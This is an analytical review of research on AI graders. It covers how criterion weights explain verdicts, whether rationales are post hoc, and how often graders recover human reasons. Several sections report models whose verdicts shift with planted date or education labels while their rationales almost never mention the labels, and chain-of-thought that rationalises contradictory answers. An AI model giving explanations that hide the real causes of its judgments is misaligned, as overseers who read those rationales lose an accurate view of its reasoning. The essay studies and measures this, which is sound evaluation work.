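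How much can changing weights explain in practice? The invented grader is an extreme case, because its two criteria always point in opposite directions. Let ρ be the correlation between two criteria whose scores vary equally, and let each criterion decide a random half of the questions. The best pooled weights are ½ and ½, the prediction misses by half the difference between the two scores, and

R² = (1 + ρ) / 2

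This gives 0 for the invented grader (ρ = −1), 0.5 for unrelated criteria and 0.965 for criteria with a correlation of 0.93. For five criteria that each determine the verdict equally often, the formula becomes (1 + 4ρ)/5, which is 0.944 at a correlation of 0.93. Changing weights would then leave less than 6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 26% for GPT-4o-mini, the most consistent of the four graders.

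The high correlations between criteria in the 2025 paper affect how its low R² can be interpreted. If the criteria nearly duplicate one another, almost any weights lead to the same verdict, so changing weights do not explain a low R² well. This holds only if the correlations are high within each grader and across individual comparisons. An average over four graders could hide a much lower correlation for DeepSeek-R1-32B, and correlations between models' total scores would not guarantee agreement on single questions.

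Even with five unrelated criteria, the formula gives an R² of 0.2, about twice the result for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Changing weights could produce a result as low as DeepSeek's only if the criteria tended to conflict, as completeness and conciseness might, or if other problems such as extraction failures added to the effect. More likely, many of that grader's verdicts didn't follow from its criterion scores under any reasonable weights. The evidence doesn't justify the same conclusion for GPT-4o-mini.

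Feuer and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2025. Their appendix defines separate weights for each cluster of similar questions and a measure of how much the weights differ between clusters, but they report no results for either. Their prompt asks the grader to think about its weights but doesn't require it to write them down. If the grader had to state them as numbers before its verdict, a reader could check each verdict by arithmetic.

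### Verdicts that no weights can justify

If an answer scores at least as high as its rival on every criterion and higher on at least one, it wins under any positive weights, so the verdict can be checked without knowing the weights. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, applied this check to MultiPref, a collection of human comparisons of AI answers. When a rater's own criterion scores favoured one answer in this way, the rater's overall choice went against it only 0.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rater's criterion scores with the average of other raters' scores, the disagreement rose to 28.8%. The check therefore needs criterion scores from the grader that gave the verdict.

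When the criteria conflict, a grader can justify either verdict by choosing suitable weights. Pan and colleagues compare two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two travel options and mentions their cost, and the other picks a single option in a few words. With weights of 0.35 on each of the first answer's strengths and 0.15 on each of the second's, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. Saying that a verdict "follows from the grader's weights" therefore means little in such cases unless the grader committed to those weights beforehand.

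Pan and colleagues also tested whether graders can identify such cases. They gave six open-weight models only the criterion results, with no text to interpret, and told them to name a winner only if one answer was ahead on some criterion and behind on none. With reasoning switched off, all six got every clear case right. But they also named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, where the rule required them to withhold a verdict. In 577 of these cases, the model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the labels. That answer always won more criteria, although the prompt had banned majority voting.

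Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in a related test, where three models with it switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. This suggests that newer graders can apply a stated rule to scores they already have, but many rubrics don't state one. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts where GPT-6.1-sol read the answers itself and had no rule for trade-offs, it named a winner without declaring the trade-off it relied on.

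### The closest repeat on newer graders

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the Arena-Hard regression on current models with weights that vary by question. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In it, 21 graders compared 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity and factual accuracy. They judged each attribute in a separate call, which should reduce the halo effect. A regression for each grader then predicted its overall choices from its attribute judgments with about 82% accuracy.

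That figure isn't directly comparable to the 2025 percentages, because random guessing between two answers is right half the time. If both choices are equally common and the errors are balanced, 82% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual choices, or about 41% of the variance. Even with 87 attributes, a fixed set of weights mispredicted nearly one choice in five.

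When the researchers split each grader's data in half, the two halves gave very similar weights (reliability between 0.91 and 0.99), but the weights differed considerably between graders. Gemma-4-31B put more weight on following instructions than on correctness, and Gemma-3-27B put more on empathy. Even if its weights are reproducible, a grader may use different ones for different questions. A grader that switches between correctness and style could produce the same average weights in any large sample. Cao and colleagues, too, fitted one set of weights per grader across 17 data sources.

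Their data does show that the best weights depend on the task. When they fitted new weights to each source's reference labels, which record the better answer according to people, an AI or a benchmark, the graders' average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Longer answers tended to win in one source and lose in another, so a grader would have been wrong to use the same weights for both.

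When Cao and colleagues gave four graders rubrics written from the six most important attributes for each source, all four graders' choices became harder to predict from their original attribute judgments. Cao and colleagues point out that a rubric names the criteria but leaves the grader to decide how much each one matters. The graders also made those attribute judgments before they saw the rubrics, so they may have judged the same qualities differently afterward.

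## Was the rationale written to justify a score already settled?

In many tests, the reasons a grader gives are not the only cause of its score. When experimenters change only an irrelevant label on the work, graders often change their verdicts, and few of their rationales mention the label. There is less evidence on whether the score is fixed before the grader writes its rationale, because most of these experiments asked for the verdict first or for no rationale.

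### Why reading the rationale is not enough

A grader of the invented proof in the first section can base its score of 6 on a note that describes the student as average and still correctly explain that the proof omits the remainder 2 case.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much the text of a chain of thought reveals about which steps mattered. They had small Qwen3 models solve mathematics problems, restarted each solution 50 times from every step, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. They counted a step as important if it clearly changed that proportion. One solution contained two remarks that looked much alike, both suggesting a possible error. A general remark about checking the problem set-up did not change the proportion, while a doubt about the coordinates of one point raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models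 that tried to identify the important steps beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best result that noise in the measurements would allow.

The same experiment shows that "already settled" is hard to define. With thinking switched on, 61% of the smallest model's responses were likely to end in the right answer from the first step onwards, up from 24% without it. Du and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before the response began. But the model still reasoned through each restarted solution, so it may have needed the later steps to reach an answer that was predictable from the start.

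An older test, from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), truncates the chain of thought after each sentence and has the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing early on, the remaining sentences were probably post hoc. But according to the paper, post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a grader might notice the missing case at once, settle on a 6 and then explain why.

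Experimenters therefore look for reasons that a grader leaves out by changing something that should not affect the score, such as the note about the student. If the score changes while the work stays the same, they know one of its causes and can check whether it appears in the rationale. Changing the work itself is less useful, because adding the missing case to the proof should raise the score and alter the rationale whether or not the note also influenced the grader.

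### From planted hints to ordinary questions

Turpin and colleagues published an early version of this test, for question answering, in 2023. As Du and colleagues describe the method, the experimenter adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models in 2025, and those models also rarely mentioned the hint.

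In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behaviour without the artificial setup of a planted hint. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No to the first question 198 times out of 200, and in the published example it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. It also answered No to the second 126 times out of 200, and in the example of that answer it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

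Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions and counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards Yes or No on that type of question, and the less accurate set of answers leaned the same way. The rates of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, with DeepSeek R1 at 0.37%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

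Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a different wording might also lead a model to recall different facts, which would produce contradictory answers without any rationalisation. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because models sometimes kept their facts for one question and altered them for its opposite. They also found that the models' internal activations partly encoded the lean toward one answer before the reasoning began. They call their evidence preliminary and do not claim to have established whether the answer came before the argument.

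### How often do graders admit to a planted cue?

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, applied the planted-cue test to six graders. Each grader compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The researchers added two sentences after each pair about the texts' origins, for example that the first dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. They then swapped these labels and had the grader judge the same pair again.

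The table gives the results for the stories. "Shift" is how many percentage points more often the grader chose the first story when it carried the favoured label (2025, or an educated author) than when the second story carried it. "Mentioned" is the share of all rationales that referred to the label.

| Grader | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
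| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The date labels must have changed Claude 3 Haiku's verdict on at least 71 of the 100 pairs, and none of its rationales mentioned a date. The true number could be higher, because the shift is a net figure and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

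On the factual questions, two graders mentioned the labels much more often. Gemma cited the date in 46% of its rationales and the author's education in 58%, and Qwen cited them in 57% and 76%. The other four stayed at or near zero on dates and at 7% or below on education. The rates may differ between the datasets because a date can be a good reason to prefer a factual answer, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date. A grader that cites the date may therefore be reasoning sensibly. An author's university education is harder to defend as a reason to prefer a short story.

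Mentioning a label in a rationale doesn't prove that it influenced the choice either. On the factual questions, 25% of Gemma's rationales and 46% of Qwen's mentioned the authors' ethnicity, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted their choices by 0 and 3 points respectively. Gender labels had little consistent effect on any grader, and no rationale mentioned them.

*The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, found no mentions from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of its GPT-4o data reappears in the later paper, so the two don't count as independent confirmation. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) also distinguished open from hidden influences. It reported that graders openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, while another bias did not appear in their stated reasons.

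*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint. Suppose a grader compares two stories of nearly equal merit and likes the imagery in one, but would not have chosen it without its date label. A rationale that mentions only the imagery gives a real reason and omits another. This is a fair defence of a single rationale, but it doesn't help an auditor who reads a hundred of them and never learns that dates were deciding cases.

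The same paper shows that counting mentions is error-prone. A model can repeat a hint in order to reject it, so the count should include only rationales that treat the hint as a reason. Only 36% of the cases flagged by one automatic detector, GPT-OSS-20B, were real acknowledgements according to human labels, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. False alarms would make graders seem to acknowledge hints more often than they do, so these errors can't explain acknowledgement rates near zero.

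Marioriyad and colleagues required graders to give their choice first and then a brief reason. Their results therefore show what graders leave out when they explain a verdict they have already given. A grader that reasons first might behave differently.

Their graders are also a few generations old, but newer ones still respond to irrelevant changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests on five graders from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The median grader changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. These figures don't measure whether the newer graders' explanations mention the influence.

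### Nearly equal summaries under changing labels

Tapwal and colleagues used pairs of summaries of the same document, both written by a single language model as paraphrases with the same meaning. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties while the other judged 92. Because the text gives a grader little reason to prefer either summary, any effect of a label is easier to see.

Five graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr) judged 1,000 pairs under five conditions:

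- **Blind:** the summaries had no labels.
- **True:** one label attributed a summary to an LLM and the other to an older machine-learning method. Since an LLM wrote both, even the "true" labels were wrong about one of them.
- **Flip:** the two labels changed places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carried credible-looking badges with no information in them.
- **Reveal-after:** the grader judged with the swapped labels, learned the correct ones, and judged again.

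Each grader also worked under three protocols. In the direct protocol, it named the better summary and explained its choice in two to four sentences. The criterion-guided protocol added an instruction to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, called "Proof-Before-Preference", the grader first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, but gave no verdict. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only those notes, which it could not change, and the totals determined the verdict.

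In two further tests, the researchers changed the style of one summary, either by padding it with redundant text or by rewriting it in a more assertive tone without altering the facts. The ranges below cover the five graders.

| Result | Direct verdict | Criterion-guided | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs called ties, no labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts revised after the label correction | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
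| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards the assertive summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Rationales that echoed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Rationales that echoed the assertive tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

Locked evidence does best in every row. The zero for ties under the direct protocol is hard to interpret, though, because the printed prompt allows a tie but the paper elsewhere describes this protocol as forcing a choice. If the graders had to choose between two equal summaries, an irrelevant label may have been the only difference they could use.

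### Did the labels cause the verdicts?

The labels affected the direct verdicts. Without them, Gemma chose the first summary in 540 of 1,000 pairs and Mistral in 550. With the "true" labels, which attributed the first summary to an LLM, both models chose it in every pair.

Swapping the labels did not send the graders to the second summary, as would be expected if they preferred work attributed to an LLM. Mistral and Zephyr still chose the first in all 1,000 pairs, and the other three chose it in 750 to 800. Adding labels changed the verdicts much more than swapping them did. The presence of labels might strengthen a preference for whichever summary comes first, though Tapwal and colleagues state that they randomised the order. There may also be a recording error, because their breakdown of the swapped-label results shows Mistral moving 25 points towards the second summary, while their counts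 show it moving 45 points towards the first.

The revisions after the correction are also hard to interpret. Under the direct protocol, Mistral first chose summary 1 in every pair with swapped labels, then revised 76% of those verdicts after being given the correct labels. Yet when the prompt included the correct labels from the start, it also chose summary 1 in every pair. The same labels thus often led to opposite verdicts, depending on whether they came in the original prompt or in a correction. Perhaps these small models tend to change their answer whenever a user tells them that something was wrong. Asking again with the labels unchanged could have tested this, but the researchers report no such control.

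Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much the rationales changed when the verdict stayed the same. They converted each rationale to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

which runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. Under the label conditions, the average distance was between 0.75 and 0.81 for every grader, and the paper concludes that graders substantially rewrote their reasons. But by this formula, a distance of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries share most of their subject matter and vocabulary, and their similarity should almost always be positive. The published figures may come from another formula, or they may be the share of rationales that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

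The distances in the padding test are more believable, at 0.08–0.11 for locked evidence, 0.14–0.18 for direct verdicts and 0.22–0.28 for the criterion-guided protocol. But they may still reflect different wording rather than different reasons, since any change to a prompt can alter the phrasing, and the paper doesn't measure how much the rationales vary after a harmless edit.

### A ratio that hides the size of the effect

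The paper's main measure of label influence on verdicts is a ratio. Let L be the rise in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, O the rise for the other summary, and T the rise in ties, with any fall counted as zero. Then

label anchoring = L / (L + O + T)

The ratio measures which way verdicts move, not how many move. If only 1% of verdicts move and all of them follow the label, the ratio is 0.01/0.01, or 1. If 14% move to the label and another 1% become ties, the ratio is 0.14/0.15, or about 0.93, even though fourteen times as many verdicts followed the label.

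The published results include a similar case, in which two of Qwen's ratios seem close but come from very different numbers of verdicts. With the "true" labels and locked evidence, the ratio was about 0.77, based on 10 extra verdicts in 1,000 for the favoured summary and 3 for the other. Under the direct protocol it was 1.00, based on 290 extra verdicts. The ratio is therefore only informative alongside the absolute shift, which Tapwal and colleagues also report.

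The results have no confidence intervals. With 1,000 pairs, chance could produce changes of about 2 points in shares as small as Qwen's under locked evidence, so a 10-verdict change is not evidence of anchoring. The shifts of 29 points or more under the direct protocol are far too large to be chance. In the style tests, the difference between the direct and criterion-guided protocols is less certain because their ranges overlap (4–11 points against 9–14 for padding).

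### Why criteria might make a grader easier to sway

Still, the criterion-guided graders had the larger shifts and the more cue-aligned rationales in both style tests. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a rubric provides criteria under which the cue can earn credit. An assertive tone can be credited as fluency or authority, and padding can be mistaken for detail. But conciseness was also one of the four criteria, so a grader that applied them evenly had a reason to mark the padded summary down.

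The criterion-guided graders may not have reasoned before choosing. The paper describes them as writing notes and scores first, but in the printed prompt the verdict comes before a short explanation, as it does in the direct prompt. None of the five graders is a reasoning model. If they followed the printed format, the experiment tested the effect of naming four criteria and provides little evidence about reasoning through them.

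Ties could also explain part of the difference. Criterion-guided graders called most unlabelled pairs ties, and a slight nudge can turn a tie into a preference. Direct graders had to choose one summary, and in about half the pairs they would already have chosen the one that the researchers later padded, so fewer of their verdicts could shift. But ties can't be the full explanation, because graders with locked evidence called even more pairs ties and their verdicts hardly shifted.

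Locking may help because redundant text gives the grader no new facts to quote. However, the protocol at once requires quotations, separates the notes from the scores, and computes the verdict from totals. Using totals favours ties by itself, because two nearly equal summaries will often get the same whole-number scores on four criteria. An experiment that kept the scores and totals but dropped the quotations would show how much they contribute.

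The lock also doesn't hide the labels. They appear beside the summaries in the printed prompt while the grader writes its notes, so a label could influence which passages the grader quotes. After writing the notes, the grader has less freedom to find new reasons, but biased notes would still lead to a biased score, even though the score would follow perfectly from the notes.

A method that produces many ties also has to detect real differences. Tapwal and colleagues had the graders compare LLM summaries with ones from four older extraction methods, and the LLM summary won at least 970 of every 1,000 comparisons. They don't state which protocol produced those results, so it is uncertain whether locked evidence separates unequal summaries as well as it identifies equal ones.

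In another check, graders compared two copies of the same summary under different labels and called 97.6% to 98.7% of the pairs ties. The protocol is again unstated, but it can't be the direct protocol if that one never produced ties. Given the high rate of ties, a label may have little effect unless the texts differ in a way the grader can cite as a reason.

### Can a model explain an answer it has been given?

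A grader that has already written its score must find reasons for it. In 2026, *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* studied the same task in question answering by giving models a question and its correct answer and asking them to explain why the answer was correct. The questions came from HotpotQA/R4C and MuSiQue. Answering them requires combining several facts, and both datasets include reference reasoning for comparison.

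The explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions the model could answer correctly on its own. Common problems were missing facts, faulty reasoning and irrelevant steps. Giving the model the supporting evidence along with the answer helped substantially on HotpotQA/R4C, but the effects on MuSiQue were weaker and less consistent.

A grader can see the work it is scoring, so it is closer to the models in this study that had evidence. But its score may be wrong, whereas every answer in the study was correct. The earlier experiment on output order found that rationales written after the score match it more often, but a model can write reasons that lead to the intended conclusion and still get the facts or the logic wrong. Developers also use explanations written from known answers as examples of good reasoning when training models, and the paper warns against assuming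 that these explanations are reliable.

### What a grader's activations reveal

Researchers with access to an open-weight model can look for a score inside it before the score appears in the text. If the grader writes its reasoning first, measuring the probability of each verdict just before it writes one is too late. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that the written reasoning already favors one verdict by then, and the final verdict merely copies it. A low probability for a rival verdict at that point is no evidence that the rival was never a candidate.

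In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced how two specialised graders, Themis and Prometheus, form a rating from 1 to 5. They gave each grader a news summary and a copy with one planted error, such as a swapped name. While the grader processed the flawed copy, they replaced its activations at a chosen layer with those from the original summary. If the rating moved back towards the original's rating, that layer carried information about the error.

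In both graders, the layers below about layer 15 compared the texts and passed the result to the final position in the prompt. Later layers turned that result into a rating, which became readable at layer 26 of 32 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The depths were the same on a second set of news articles. Vasava and Jiang kept only the cases where the error had changed the rating, so their account leaves out errors that the graders missed.

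Both graders were prompted to output only a number, so this result is not evidence that a rationale is post hoc. A model that must produce a rating as its next token has to form it somewhere in its layers. Layer 26 is a depth within that one computation, and the same process could just as well happen after a page of written reasoning.

Reading off a verdict may also give too late an estimate of when it formed. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, edited activations in 41 graders. In pairwise comparisons, edits could reliably change the verdict starting at a median of about 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict became readable only at about 91%. When graders scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, in the last tenth of the network.

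Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that a grader's activations contain some information, that changing those activations can change the verdict, and that the grader used the information to reach its verdict. Their experiments support the first two claims but not the third. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better on the surface, 50 graders agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while small classifiers trained on the same graders' activations reached 84.6%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the classifiers still reached 68.6%. A grader's activations can therefore contain a signal that identifies the better answer even when the grader chooses the worse one. So finding a score-like signal before the rationale wouldn't show that the grader had settled on that score.

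Other work has the same limit. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four graders' activations before the verdict predicted which of their verdicts would change with the order of the answers. The paper concludes that this shows a predictive signal but does not show that the graders used it. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) studied how bias appears in graders' activations. By default, it prompted the graders to score without written reasoning, after checking that its key findings also held with written reasoning.

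A probe that read the activations just before the first word of a rationale could predict the score well even if the grader needed its written analysis to reach that score. For example, those activations may already reflect weakness in a proof with two missing cases, and the proof may receive a low score whether or not the score depends on the written analysis.

Repeated sampling can partly answer this question without access to activations. Every run on the same prompt is in the same state just before the rationale begins, so if the runs end in different scores, the prompt alone had not fixed the score. The variance formula given earlier then separates variation between rationales from variation in the final choice of a number. If every run ends in the same score, the score was predictable from the start, but the grader may still have needed to write the rationale to reach it.

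## Can a grader reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons?

A grader can pick the answer that people prefer and still miss most of the reasons they gave for preferring it. In a 2026 test of 19 models, the best recovered about 40% of the human reasons. One model recovered almost twice as many reasons as another that chose the preferred answer about equally often. It is less certain how much of the gap between the models' reasons and people's comes from bad reasoning, because people's lists are incomplete too.

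Comparing scores alone would miss such cases, like the correct 6 that one grader gave the invented proof because it was tidy and long. To catch them, researchers also need a standard for the reasons. They can ask people for their reasons, or plant an error so that they know the right reason in advance.

### Counting the human reasons that a grader recovers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, built such a standard from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compare two answers and explain their preferences. They used 1,000 comparisons covering general conversation, code, science and several languages. GPT-5 split the explanations for each comparison into separate reasons and dropped vague remarks such as "Response 2 is better". The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.4.

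The grader sees the same two answers, lists five reasons in order of importance, and then gives its verdict. A second model compares the two lists and scores how fully the grader expressed each human reason. A 1 means a full match, and a 0 means that the reason is absent, contradicted or too vague to locate. Each of the grader's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single sweeping remark can't earn credit for several. The metric is

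reason recovery = average over comparisons of (best total match score / number of human reasons)

The paper's name for this is "rationale consistency", but it differs from rationale-score consistency. Rationale consistency compares the grader's reasons with people's reasons and does not measure whether the grader's reasons fit its verdict.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for ads for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress" and adds "count limit 100". People preferred answer B and gave four reasons. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B.

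| Human reason | Recovered by o3 | Recovered by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, "Tips" | Yes | No |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | No | No |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Yes | No |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Yes | No |

o3-mini came close on the length limit. It praised B for labelling its ads "Under 100 Characters" and faulted A for not mentioning the limit, but it gave no sign of having checked the length of any ad. o3 pointed out that at least two of A's ads run to 110–120 characters. So the two graders have the same verdict, but o3 recovers 3 of the 4 reasons and o3-mini recovers none.

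The human list also depends on how the annotators read the request, which doesn't specify whether the limit is 100 characters or 100 words. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters, but only if the count includes hashtags.

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually describes a model that pretends to have the goals its developers want, but their test doesn't examine models' goals.

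The 19 models had similar accuracy, choosing the preferred answer in roughly 76% to 82% of comparisons, but their reason recovery ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4. Reason recovery was almost 50% lower for o3-mini than for o3, and it was well below Gemini 3 Pro's for Gemini 3 Flash, despite the two Gemini models' similar accuracy.

GPT-5 recovered less than half of the reasons, on average, even when it chose the right answer, so wrong choices can't explain the low scores. Its overall average of 0.359 includes comparisons it got wrong, where one would expect it to recover fewer reasons. But even if it recovered none in those, its accuracy of at least 76% means that it averaged at most 0.47 when it was right (0.359/0.76 = 0.47).

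### Does the matching work?

Since a language model does the matching, Wang and colleagues tried two of them. Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1 gave the graders nearly identical recovery scores (R² = 0.983). The researchers also assembled a second dataset of 207 creative-writing comparisons, with reasons from a different group of annotators. For nine graders, the results on the two datasets were:

| Grader | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
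|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.293 | 0.257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.288 | 0.332 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.282 | 0.303 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.253 | 0.222 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.242 | 0.190 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.217 | 0.191 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 | 0.177 |

The two rankings are similar (rank correlation 0.85), though the top four graders change places. The metric therefore seems to measure something stable about a grader.

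Neither check shows that a person would accept the matches, because two models can make the same mistakes. In one published example, the matching looks too lenient. A user asks how to stop futurize, a tool that converts Python 2 code to Python 3, from adding imports of a module called builtins. One human reason is that answer A's method disables all imports instead of only those. The example counts this reason as recovered because the grader wrote that A fails to mention that imports may need adjusting by hand, which is a different complaint. Without that match, the grader's recovery would fall from 3/4 to 2/4.

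### Human lists leave out valid reasons

A grader also loses credit when it gives a good reason that the human list lacks. In another published example, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. GPT-5 objected that one answer never acknowledged Douglas Hurd, the politician the user probably meant. A human annotator had also noted that the man's first name was Douglas, but the splitting step discarded the remark as extraneous, so GPT-5's objection matched nothing on the human list.

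GPT-5 still recovered all three listed reasons in that case. But only five reasons are allowed, so each valid reason that is not on the list takes the place of one that could have matched. The splitting prompt also keeps only faults, so a grader gets no credit for explaining what the better answer does well.

The paper doesn't report how many of the listed reasons a second group of people would recover, so a score of 0.36 is hard to interpret. If people typically recovered half of one another's reasons, GPT-5 would be fairly close to human performance, but if they recovered 90%, it would be far below. The lists for HelpSteer3 draw on several annotators' comments, so a single careful person would probably miss some reasons too.

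A match doesn't establish that the reason caused the verdict, either, which requires the kind of changed-input test described in the previous section.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *PRIMEAPE*, though they acknowledge the same problem of omitted reasons. Their annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and wrote a separate rationale for each of five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. The researchers then used a model trained to detect whether one text implies another, rather than matching lists. They measured "coverage", which is how strongly the grader's rationale implies the sentences in the human one. Among 12 graders, coverage ranged from 22.5% for Qwen2.5-7B to 39.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

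In their results, average coverage was 36% to 39% when the grader agreed with the human preference and 21% to 23% when it disagreed. Graders' rationales therefore include more of the human reasoning when the verdicts match, but still less than half of it. Judging each criterion in a separate call roughly doubled the length of the rationales, from 33 words to 65, but raised coverage only from 29.4% to 31.1%.

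Mikhailov and colleagues did not check the coverage measure against human judgments, and only one annotator labelled each pair, so the percentages are rough. They did have people read a sample of the graders' rationales without seeing the answers. When a grader's verdict was wrong, the readers could still identify it from the rationale 87% of the time. A consistency audit would pass most of these rationales because they support the verdict the grader gave.

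### Planting the right reason

Experimenters don't need a complete human list of errors if they plant an error in one of two otherwise similar answers. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* uses such pairs. GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of each correct answer by inventing a fact, reversing the logic, overstating a claim or omitting an important qualification. When a grader chose the correct answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether the grader's rationale identified a relevant difference between the two.

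On a set of hard pairs, 91.7% of the rationales for Claude Haiku 4.5's correct verdicts passed, compared with 85.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper calls this measure exploratory, and the samples were too small to rank the graders reliably. The 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, which fits a sample of about nine rationales.

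The checker also tended to be too strict. On 120 rationales a person had labelled, it passed none the person had failed, but it rejected 12.8% of those the person had passed, mostly when the planted error was an omission. The true rates may therefore be somewhat higher.

A grader can also be poor even if it usually gives acceptable reasons for its correct verdicts. GPT-4o-mini gave an acceptable reason for 75% of its correct verdicts, but so few of its verdicts on these pairs were correct that it gave both a correct verdict and an acceptable reason only 20.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave both 76.9% of the time.

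### Comparing rationales by their wording

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* compares the overall wording of rationales instead of counting reasons. Seven models and two certified raters scored 30 emails by American students of Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. Only one rater's rationales were available. The researchers converted these and the models' rationales into embeddings and measured their cosine similarity, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

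The paper's tables don't support its conclusion that similarity was consistently higher when a model's score matched the rater's. For six of the seven models, average similarity was higher when the scores differed by one point than when they matched. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average, for example, was 0.62 for one-point differences and 0.57 for matching scores. Most of these averages cover only 10 to 19 essays, and one covers a single essay, so the safest reading is that a one-point gap had no clear effect on similarity.

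Across models, closer agreement on scores did not mean more similar rationales either. GPT-4o agreed most closely with the rater's scores, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86, but its rationales had an average similarity of 0.45 when the scores matched. OpenAI's o1 had a kappa of 0.66 and an average similarity of 0.60.

The method is too crude to establish that GPT-4o reached the right scores for the wrong reasons. Before comparing the rationales, the researchers removed all non-English characters, including any Chinese that a rationale quoted from the email as evidence. They also removed common words using a standard list that includes "not", so "the register is appropriate" and "the register is not appropriate" became the same text.

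### Noticing an error without finding it

A grader that says a solution is flawed should be able to point to the flaw. Mittal and Arike (2026) tested this in *C²-Faith* using 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems. People had approved every step of these solutions. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each so that it no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Three graders read both the altered and the intact solutions in full, and for each one either named the first faulty step or reported no error.

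| Grader | Reported an error in the altered solution | Named the altered step | Reported an error in the intact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

When the graders correctly reported an error in an altered solution, they named a step other than the altered one 28% to 37% of the time. A study that recorded only "flawed" or "not flawed" would count all of those cases as successes.

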